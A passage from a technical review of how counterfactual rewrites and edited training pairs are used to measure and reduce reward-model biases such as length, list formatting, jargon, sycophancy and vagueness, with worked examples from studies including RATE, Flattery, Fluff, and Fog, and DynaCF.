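The length coefficient could shrink in the same way if LMSYS could control for quality. LMSYS acknowledges that on a reasoning question, writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression then attributes some of the improvement to length and lowers the score of the model that wrote the better answer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the controls, but adding more style features does not solve this problem.

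### Hidden differences and missing prompts

Neither matching nor regression can remove a difference that nobody measured, but a researcher can calculate how large that difference would have to be to explain a result. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for matched studies. Suppose answers with lists win 62 of 100 matched pairs, or odds of 1.63 to 1. If lists have no effect, a hidden advantage of 0.49 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, perhaps from clearer organisation, would produce that win rate on average. An advantage of only 0.2 points would produce 62 or more wins about one time in ten. The result is therefore doubtful unless even small hidden differences seem implausible.

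Matching can also change which prompts the data represent. In this invented example, the model often answers how-to questions both with and without lists, but rarely uses lists for facts or stories.

| Type of prompt | Prompts sampled | Prompts with a matched pair | Effect of lists on win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How-to | 500 | 300 | +20 points |
| Factual | 300 | 15 | −10 points |
| Creative | 200 | 40 | −20 points |

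Across all 1,000 prompts, lists would raise the win rate by 3 points on average. In the matched data the average is 14 points, because how-to questions make up 85% of the matched prompts but only half of the full set. Even if every pair were perfectly matched, this estimate would be wrong for the policy's actual users.

If the researcher recorded the type of each prompt, reweighting the types to their original shares would recover the 3 points on average. But the estimate for factual questions would come from 15 pairs, with a standard error of about 13 points. Drawing more responses would help if the model occasionally answers a factual question with a list. If it never does, the researcher has to ask it for a list explicitly.

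## How close can an automatic rewrite come to a true counterfactual?

When an answer has no match, a language model can create one by rewriting the answer while keeping most of its wording. But the model usually makes other changes besides the requested one. GPT-4o corrects spelling when asked to change a film review's first letter, and it fixes capitals and punctuation when asked to make an answer longer. The original and the rewrite then differ in several ways, as other pairs of answers do.

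### What changes besides the target

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects on four properties that a program can compute: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three of the four and roughly how far to move them. They split each resulting change into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. For the best model, the part at right angles was typically 72% as large as the whole change. Some of this comes from changing the three requested properties in the wrong proportions, such as adding too much length and too little formality, so the figure overstates the side effect on the fourth. A test with only two properties is easier to interpret. When asked for harder text, with no mention of formality, the same model also made the text more formal.

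Models still caused severe side effects when told to change nothing else. Sampling four rewrites from a small model and keeping the closest one lowered the figure to 67%, which was better than any larger model managed in a single attempt. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Current ones may edit more carefully, but within the study, newer and larger models did little better on this measure than older and smaller ones.

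### Rewriting twice

The obvious way to estimate how an attribute of a response affects a reward model's score is to take the average score of responses that have the attribute and subtract the average score of those that lack it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimator. Like any plain difference in means, it can be confounded.

A single-rewrite estimator compares each response with a version in which a language model has switched the attribute. This holds the topic and most of the wording fixed, but it compares an edited text with an unedited one. RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, has the model switch the attribute back in a second rewrite, then compares the two rewrites. The table shows which score is subtracted from which.

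| Estimator | If the original has the attribute | If the original lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single rewrite | original − rewrite | rewrite − original |
| Double rewrite | rewrite back − rewrite | rewrite − rewrite back |

In one of the paper's examples, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o makes it start with a consonant by cutting the first two words, and it also corrects the typos. The score rises to −5.6. When asked to restore the vowel, GPT-4o puts "It was" back but leaves the spelling correct, and the score stays at −5.6. The two estimates of the effect of an opening vowel are

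single rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

double rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

By the single rewrite, an opening vowel appears to cost two points, but the typos account for the whole difference.

### When the errors cancel

To see why this works, suppose the reward is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone. The other, e, depends on features the rewriter may disturb, such as spelling. If the attribute's effect is τ, then for a response that has it,

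single rewrite = τ + e(original) − e(rewrite)

double rewrite = τ + e(rewrite back) − e(rewrite).

The original keeps its writer's spelling, so the error in the single rewrite can be large and can have the same sign for every response. In the double rewrite, the same editor produces both texts. If that editor leaves spelling in the same state on average each time, the averages of the two e terms are equal and cancel. This works even for side effects that nobody has listed or noticed.

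Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. The first assumption is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. The second is that these side effects add to the reward without interacting with the attribute or with the features that stay fixed. They present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate in at least some situations.

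Reading difficulty probably violates the assumption about direction. If a model makes a text more formal when making it harder and less formal when making it easier, the two rewrites also differ in formality, and the double rewrite's estimate of the effect of difficulty includes the effect of formality. A rewriter that fixed only half of the remaining typos each time would also confound the comparison, because the second rewrite would have fewer typos than the first.

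A more serious failure occurs when a rewrite in one direction destroys information. Reber and colleagues print a random sample of rewritten responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness. One original response summarises the treatment options for anxiety and scores 0.164. Told to make it unhelpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. Told to make that helpful again, it could not recover the lost details and asked what help the user needed regarding pills, which scores 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.117 when the unhelpful rewrite is compared with the original, but −0.007 when it is compared with the second rewrite. Across the seven responses in the sample that were originally helpful, the average effect is 0.038 with single rewrites and almost exactly zero with double rewrites. Seven responses are too few to estimate anything,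 but they show how an edit that can't be undone may hide a real effect.

An interaction between length and formatting causes a different error. Suppose extra length adds one point to plain text and two points to neatly formatted text, and the rewriter formats all its output. If the researcher is asking about the original responses, which are plain, the true effect is one point. The double rewrite gives two points, the effect for formatted text, because both of its texts are formatted.

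### Adding an attribute and removing it

The average treatment effect combines the effect among responses that already have the attribute, which we learn by removing it, with the effect among responses that lack it, which we learn by adding it. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to agree. A third warning in an answer about medicines may add nothing for a reader who has seen two, while a first warning may matter a great deal.

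A developer who worries that a policy will start adding lists needs the effect of lists among responses that lack them. The average effect over all responses can mislead, because it also counts responses that already have lists and so depends on how common lists are in the data. For example, lists might add 2 points in the responses that have them, but only 0.5 if added to the others. If 20% of responses have lists, the average effect is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. If 80% have them, the average is 1.7 points, even with the same reward model.

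Separating the two effects also reveals an error that their average can hide. Suppose an attribute adds 0.5 points to every response, and the rewriter's polishing adds 1 point. With single rewrites, the effect estimated by removing the attribute is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, because the version without it is the polished one. The effect estimated by adding the attribute is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the two groups are the same size, the errors cancel and the average is the correct 0.5, but they don't cancel if one group needs more polishing than the other.

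### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues created that kind of imbalance on purpose by adding typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then gradually raising the share of misspelled words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates of the effect of an opening vowel became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The test suits the method unusually well, because GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whatever opening letter it is told to use.

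Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a text is, so length should have hardly any effect on the score. The researchers drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews and varied the correlation between length and sentiment. The share of positive reviews that were long ranged from 50% to 100%, as did the share of negative reviews that were short. At 100%, every positive review was long and every negative one short, so no comparison of the original texts could separate length from sentiment. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply as the correlation rose. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward and the double-rewrite estimate did not.

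The true effect of an attribute on a real reward model's scores is unknown, but an estimate of it should at least stay the same when only the mix of data changes. Reber and colleagues tested this on 5,148 HelpSteer responses by making helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect grew with the correlation. The rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less than the single-rewrite one.

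These are good tests of whether the method resists correlations in the data, but weaker tests of its assumptions, because none focuses on an attribute whose side effects clearly depend on the direction of the rewrite.

### Length in real reward models

For several high-ranking public reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to correct the biases of another, including its apparent preference for length. Judged by the double-rewrite estimates, the new model was a smaller improvement than it first appeared, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

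What this result shows about length depends on what the rewriter adds. The instruction was to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, so the extra words should carry little new information. Ordinary long answers often contain more information, and the naive estimate counts the effect of that information as an effect of length. Padding an answer could therefore change a reward model's score only slightly, even if the model scores ordinary long answers much higher than short ones.

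The double rewrite may also understate the effect of length if the second rewrite only partly reverses the first. One answer in the paper's sample was a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The longer version explained each item, and the score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. The version GPT-4o shortened from that scored 0.163, but it still explained the first item, which the original had only named. So the fall in the estimated effect, from 0.040 to 0.010, may come partly from the shortened version's better formatting and partly from a smaller difference in length and content.

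A small average effect may still be harmful, because strong optimisation can amplify a small bias in the reward model. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a policy trained on its scores.

### From an average to a training pair

The errors of a double rewrite cancel only on average. The solid-state drive answer is one of eight that Reber and colleagues sampled at random from their length experiment, which used answers to questions from a Reddit forum. For each answer, we can subtract the shorter text's score from the longer text's score.

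| | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Smallest difference | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Largest difference | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Answers where the longer text scores higher | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The double rewrite removes most of the apparent effect, but individual pairs vary by far more than the remaining average effect. The standard deviation is about 0.007, so a researcher would need around 55 answers to bring the standard error down to 0.001. Measuring the average effect this way is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

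Individual bad rewrites matter more in training, because each pair has its own label. If the developer labels the version meant to be more helpful as better, the anxiety example becomes a pair in which the chosen response asks a vague question and the rejected one at least names two treatments. The reward model will learn from that pair even if the rewrites are accurate on average across the data set.

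Random side effects do relatively little harm in training because they don't predict the label, but systematic ones are dangerous. Suppose a developer adds flattery to a thousand answers and labels every rewrite as rejected. If the rewriter also polishes every answer, the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing polish. In their experiment with planted lists, Zhang and colleagues showed that a small number of pairs can be enough for this when a feature always predicts the label.

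Using the rewrite and the rewrite back as the pair gives both texts the polish that rewriting adds. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also builds its test pairs for five biases from this sequence of original, rewrite and rewrite back. This requires a second rewrite per pair and moves the training text further from what people or models normally write. It does not help with side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite, since those still correlate with the label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and trains on a language model's approximations.

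### Checking the rewrites

One way to check a rewriter is to have it reverse its own edit. If it changes only the target, this should restore the original distribution of rewards. When Reber and colleagues tried this with the sentiment of chatbot responses, the distribution shifted, so the rewriter must have changed something else that affected the rewards. But passing this check doesn't prove that the rewriter changed only the target. If it added formality in one direction and removed it in the other, the rewards would return to where they started, and double rewriting can't correct that error.

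Reading a sample of the rewrites catches other failures. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, so they added an instruction not to. They also found that some attributes didn't apply to some texts. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites it had become a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

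In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran more formal checks on newer rewriters (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). They first checked whether the rewrites had the target attribute and how many of the original responses already had it.

| Attribute | Originals with it | Rewrites with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triple spaces between words | 0% | 99.2% |
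| A short checklist for reporting misconduct | 0% | 91.8% |
| Praise for the user's vigilance | 33.1% | 99.9% |
| Long bullets instead of short ones | 29.7% | 77.3% |

In the last row, the share of responses with long bullets rose by only 48 percentage points, so about half of the pairs don't contain the intended contrast. If the average reward rose by 0.5 points and nothing else in the rewrites mattered, the effect of actually switching the attribute would be about 0.5/0.48, or just over 1 point.

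The other checks tested whether the rewrites changed anything besides the target. GPT-5-mini graded most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for differing only in the target. A language model that saw original and rewritten responses without being told the attribute could usually name it. The three rewriters also produced positively correlated changes in reward. Each check could still miss unintended changes. GPT-5-mini was grading some of its own rewrites, a model asked to name a difference will tend to name the most conspicuous one, and all three rewriters can make the same unintended change, such as tidying the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they fully separated the target from other changes. To save money, they also used the original response as the version without the attribute, so their comparisons lack RATE's correction. The missing correction probably matters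 less here than it would for film reviews, because language models wrote the originals and left fewer typos to fix.

Testing an edit in both directions provides some protection without a second rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose reasons why one response outscored another. It accepts a reason only if adding the feature to the lower-scoring response raises that response's reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that response's reward. Any polish the rewrite adds makes the first test easier to pass and the second harder. In 21 of the 24 reported combinations of explanation method and reward model, reasons passed the adding test more often than the removing test. Polish would produce this pattern, but adding a feature may also be easier than removing one.

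Some researchers filter rewrites instead of correcting for their errors. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editor must leave even awkward phrasing alone and may declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus tries once to fix any that fail, and the researchers discard those that fail again. This raises the average quality of the remaining pairs, but it can also remove the kinds of text where the attribute is hardest to isolate, much as matching removes prompts without a match.

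Programs can partly check whether a rewrite has changed only what it was meant to change. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses edited pairs to find out which language-model judges react to formatting, length or the order of the answers. A rewriter that shortens a text, for example, has to preserve its claims, sentiment and numbers. Shin and Sala keep only pairs that pass programmatic checks, but they still describe preservation as difficult to guarantee.

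Good rewrites are especially important for their method because it averages squared score changes. Suppose a judge ignores formatting, but flaws in the rewrites raise its score by one point half the time and lower it by one point otherwise. The average change is zero, so a RATE-style estimate would correctly find no effect. But the average squared change is 1, the same as for a judge that always adds a point for formatting. Flawed rewrites can still be useful, though. Reweighting judges this way reduced the error on rating tasks by 7.4% on average compared with the best existing method for each data set.

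Edits need much less checking when a program can make them entirely. Shin and Sala's program swaps two answers word for word, and the edits to the mathematics problems in the shortcut study only replace or remove a sentence stating someone's opinion. Such edits leave the rest of the text identical, but they work only for attributes whose location in the text is known.

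## Can edited pairs train away a bias that has been named?

One way to remove a measured bias from a reward model, such as a preference for lists or flattery, is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited texts to the training data so that the unwanted feature no longer predicts the label. Researchers first tried this on film reviews, and some of the problems they found recurred when it was applied to reward models years later.

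### Edited film reviews

The early work, from 2019 to 2021, concerned classifiers, which assign a label to a single text. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews labelled positive or negative so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned the "worst" scenes in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

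Suppose 70% of the horror reviews in the original data are negative. A classifier can learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review. Editors have no reason to remove the word, so every horror review gets an edited copy that still contains it but has the opposite label. In the combined data, exactly half of the horror reviews are negative, so the word no longer predicts the label.

The table shows the accuracy of a simple linear classifier.

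| Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% |

A classifier trained only on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions, and doubling the number of originals hardly helped. Training on both originals and revisions lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 1.4 points compared with training on the same number of originals, but "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting sentiment. Across five types of model and three other sources of text (Amazon, Twitter and Yelp), the combined data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

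Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues explain this in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) with a regression like the earlier one, where a noisy measurement of quality gave length a weight of ρs² / (1 − ρ² + s²). If every text had a copy with the opposite quality and the same length, the correlation ρ between quality and length would be zero, and so would the weight on length, however large the noise s². Editing can therefore remove the bias without making quality easier to detect.

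Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea by replacing parts of the training reviews with random words. Replacing the passages that people had identified as deciding the sentiment lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing everything else lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp, which suggests that the other words had helped only within film reviews. They call their analysis speculative because real text doesn't divide into causes and other features as neatly as the regression does.

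### What the editors left alone

The same protection can make a model ignore words that matter, as Joshi and He (2021) showed for natural language inference in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In this task, a model decides whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the description says two children are eating pizza, and the statement says two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the statement. If all the edits change verbs, the model learns to rely on verbs. It may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three", because the number stayed the same within every training pair and so seemed irrelevant, like "horror" in the film reviews.

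Joshi and He also analyzed a linear model of the problem for the case where the spurious feature is as predictive as all the genuine features combined. If the features that editors change carry too small a share of the genuine signal, a model trained with the edits makes larger errors than one trained without them, even on data where the spurious correlation has disappeared.

Their experiments showed the same pattern. Compared with training on the same number of unedited examples, training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on word replacements and from 69.3% to 55.0% on negations. With the total number of examples fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on a different data set.

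Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. Statements containing "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edited data strengthened this link, probably because inserting "not" is an easy way to contradict something. Accuracy on statements that contained a negation but were not contradictions fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of new, unedited ones. Joshi and He found that edited examples had an advantage on the inference task only below about 2,000 examples, and none for RoBERTa, the better pretrained of the two models they compared.

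Later researchers tried more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a model to make larger and looser changes, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than careful human edits did. The number of edits also matters. In *CREST* (2023), machine edits equal to 4% of a film review data set improved results on every outside data set, but at 85% those results began to decline.

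The film review editors changed only the sentiment, so they didn't need to know which other features were spurious. Researchers working on reward models usually name a spurious feature instead, change it, and keep the original preference. They can do this without finding every genuine reason for preferring a response, as long as the feature they change isn't one of those reasons.

### Five named biases

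*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (ICLR 2026) applies this approach to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The team, mostly at the University of Pennsylvania, first measured how much reward models and people favored each one.

They collected 100 questions per feature. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from a public chatbot site. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology. GPT-4o answered each question, and two successive rewrites of its answer, as in RATE, produced one version with more of the feature and one with less.

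Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The team then calculated two figures for each reward model. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the model scores higher the version that the human majority rejected. A model can have the same skew as the human majority and still be miscalibrated, because even if both favor flattery half the time, they may favor it in different pairs.

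Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Three language models tested as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

The team looked for the source of the reward models' biases in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

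This is consistent with the reward models having learned the features from the training data and exaggerated them, but the audit can't establish that they did. The structured answers in the training data may also have been better answers, or the reward models may have inherited the preferences from their underlying language models. Training the same model on data without the imbalance would test whether the imbalance caused the preferences.

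### Adding the bias to the rejected response

To reduce a bias, the team looked for training pairs in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response only. For jargon, the new pair might contain a good plain answer, labelled as better, and a worse answer filled with technical terms. The team continued training each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples from the chatbot site to keep the new data close to normal conversations.

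Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied widely between features.

| Feature | Reward models choose it | People choose it | Change in reward models' rate | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 points | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
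| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Jargon and vagueness account for all of the average improvement, since the changes for the other three add up to a small increase. Only the intervals for jargon and vagueness exclude zero, so the increases for structure and sycophancy could be due to chance. The intervals are probably too wide, though, because the calculation treats the results before and after training as separate samples when they come from the same pairs.

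*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* attributes the two increases to overcorrection, and the columns on people's choices support this. The reward models favoured structured answers about as much as people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. People disliked jargon, while the reward models wrongly showed almost no preference either way. Penalising a feature in training brings a model closer to people's preferences when the model favours that feature more than people do.

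The human votes are also noisy. The agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three raters choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy. The comparison is rough because they could also call a tie, but even a perfect reward model would often disagree with majorities this unstable. That may be why the reward models' rate of choosing longer answers moved 15 points toward the human rate while miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points.

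Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 86%, but in that case the three raters were members of the research team, because the questions required specialist knowledge. The largest improvement is therefore in agreement with the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was about.

Correcting for length, jargon and vagueness in a single run reduced miscalibration by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, close to the reductions from separate runs. It lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. So at least these three corrections don't seem to interfere with one another.

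### Dislike where indifference was wanted

Both versions in a test pair come from the same answer, whereas the chosen response in a training pair was already better than the rejected one before anyone added the feature. The two responses in a training pair therefore differ in quality as well as in the feature.

Suppose a reward model scores a response as its quality plus b points if it has the feature. In each training pair, the chosen response is one point better in quality, and only the rejected response has the feature. The chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score is then 1 − b. The table compares the Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs with two alternatives.

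| Points for the feature (b) | Feature always in the rejected response | Feature equally often in the chosen response | Same answer with and without the feature, labelled a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.13 |

When the feature is always in the rejected response, the loss keeps falling as b becomes more negative. Even a reward model that gives the feature no weight can lower its loss by penalizing it. The gradient from these pairs shrinks as the penalty grows but never reverses, so the final value of b depends on how long training lasts and what other data the model is trained on.

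The other two designs have their lowest loss at zero. In the first, which is the balancing described earlier for length, the developer also adds the feature to chosen responses and keeps their labels. In the second, the developer labels a clean counterfactual pair as a tie, which counts as half a win for each side. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses tie labels for this purpose.

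When the edits are always on the same side of the pair, the reward model can also learn to recognise signs of editing. Kaushik and colleagues found that a classifier could tell original film reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy, but this didn't help predict sentiment, because the revisions were as often positive as negative. In the reward model's training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only rejected responses, so the reward model may learn to penalise the polish of a rewrite along with the jargon.

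A reward model can be right to penalize a feature. If a developer wants to match people's taste, the model should penalize padding, since people preferred the padded version only a third of the time. Sycophancy is harder to judge, because the raters were evenly split and a developer may want less flattery than raters would choose. For such a developer, the fall in the reward models' preference for flattery is progress, even though their disagreement with the raters may have risen.

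### Same content, different length

A purer comparison would change the length while holding the content fixed. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) attempts this with two types of rewrite. The first changes an answer's length but keeps its meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. The second changes the content but keeps the length, for example by removing details or replacing facts.

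Kim and colleagues sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 rewrites. They discarded the original labels and had a reference reward model score the responses. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. They shorten A to B's length, lengthen B to A's, and check whether each change makes the model prefer B. If more than half of these rewrites reverse the preference, they classify the pair as length-biased. They classified 47% of pairs this way.

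These reversals become training data. The shortened A is now the rejected response, and B, which is the same length, is the chosen one. Kim and colleagues add pairs in which the original A beats a version of A that has the same length but different content. The final set contains 412,286 pairs.

The method avoids pairing a plain good answer with a padded bad one, but it relies on the strong assumption that when two responses are about equally long, the reference model's preference reflects the quality of their content. Suppose A is the sleep answer of more than a hundred words and B is the single sentence of 24 words. Shortening A to B's length would almost certainly remove some of its advice. If the reference model then prefers B, the missing advice may be the reason, and the original preference for A may have been correct.

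The longer version of the paper, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), includes sample rewrites that show other problems. One was meant to change only length, but it also changes tone and format by turning a paragraph about a musician's albums into chatty bullet points. Another was meant to worsen the content at a fixed length, but it adds the names of hit songs, which arguably makes the answer more informative. The training label would still favour the original.

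Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each rewrite had preserved or changed the meaning as instructed, and about 99% passed. But they had trained the classifier on the same rewrites, using the instruction given to GPT-4o-mini as the correct answer. The classifier could have learned to recognise which instruction had produced a rewrite without learning whether GPT-4o-mini had followed it.

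The reward model lost its preference for length after retraining. Kim and colleagues tested it on human comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original model agreed with people in 24.9% of these cases and the retrained one in 49.3%. Chance agreement is 50%, so length no longer misled the model, but this isn't evidence that it recognised the better answer. Its average score on the first version of RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after.

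The policies provide better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained one policy with each reward model and compared both with a larger chatbot.

| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Retrained on edited pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The new policy's answers were a little over half as long and won slightly more often even without the length adjustment. This is hard to explain if the retrained reward model had learned nothing about quality, so the model may judge this policy's answers more accurately than the benchmark's. The adjusted figure needs more caution because it estimates how each policy would do at a length it seldom writes.

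Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality. The policy wrote similarly short answers but had an adjusted win rate of only 12.2%, which suggests that brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. However, they trained it with different software and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

### Using rewrites only to find suspicious pairs

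Errors in a rewrite do less damage if no reward model trains on the rewritten text. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites only to decide how much weight each original pair should get in training. It applies simple rules to remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen response. If this changes the reward model's preference a lot, the model is probably relying on those features, and the pair gets less weight.

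Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected response, and m′ its lead after the rewrite. The sensitivity of a pair is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of rewrites that reverse the preference,

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. The pair's weight is the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s. If the long sleep answer leads by 1.2 points with its list and 0.9 without, the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the lead falls to 0.2, the sensitivity is 1 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The label stays the same in both cases.

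Liu and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes and tested them on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers to hard questions are the verbose ones.

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | Ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
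| 8 billion parameters | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

On the hard questions, the smaller model went from being misled by style to scoring at chance, while the larger one ended somewhat above chance. Neither lost much on the easy questions, where style favours the right answer. Simply reducing the weight on style would have lowered the easy scores, so some of the improvement must come from better use of content.

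The weights need to be recalculated as the reward model trains. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on hard questions fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model doesn't yet have the biases the method is meant to detect, so its sensitivities pick out the wrong pairs. Recalculating the weights regularly after a short warm-up raised accuracy, and more frequent updates raised it further.

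The size of m also affects the weights. As a reward model becomes more confident, its leads usually grow, and the same proportional change produces a larger s. DynaCF may therefore reduce the influence of all confident pairs, not just those that depend on style. Training with the same weights shuffled among the pairs would show how much of the gain comes from reducing the influence of the right pairs.

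Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may sometimes remove useful information, and that they check only the chosen response. A rejected response could therefore lose because of its style without lowering the pair's weight.

### Which label is right

The three studies used different reward models, training data and tests, so their numbers can't show which method works best. The studies also make different assumptions about the label.

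| Method | Source of the label | When it teaches the wrong lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | The original preference, after the rejected response gains the feature | People like the feature or don't mind it |
| Kim and colleagues | A reference reward model comparing responses of similar length | The rewrite damaged the content, or the reference model judges content poorly |
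| Liu and colleagues | The original preference, sometimes with less weight | The original judge was wrong, or the surface feature was a good reason for the choice |

Suppose a judge preferred the long sleep answer only because of its list, although the short answer gave better advice. Only the method of Kim and colleagues could reverse the label. DynaCF could reduce the error's influence but not correct the label. The method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* wouldn't use this pair, since one response already has a list. It would try to counteract the error with other pairs.

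If the long answer really was better, reversing the label would do the most harm. DynaCF would lose some good evidence about sleep advice, but it wouldn't teach the reward model that the advice was bad.

A small set of human judgments on clean pairs can show which correction a feature needs before training starts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had human judgments on 100 such pairs for structure, and people preferred structured answers about as often as the reward models did. On that evidence, the 750 training pairs that penalised structure were unnecessary if the aim was to match human preferences.

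## Can edited pairs remove biases that nobody has named?

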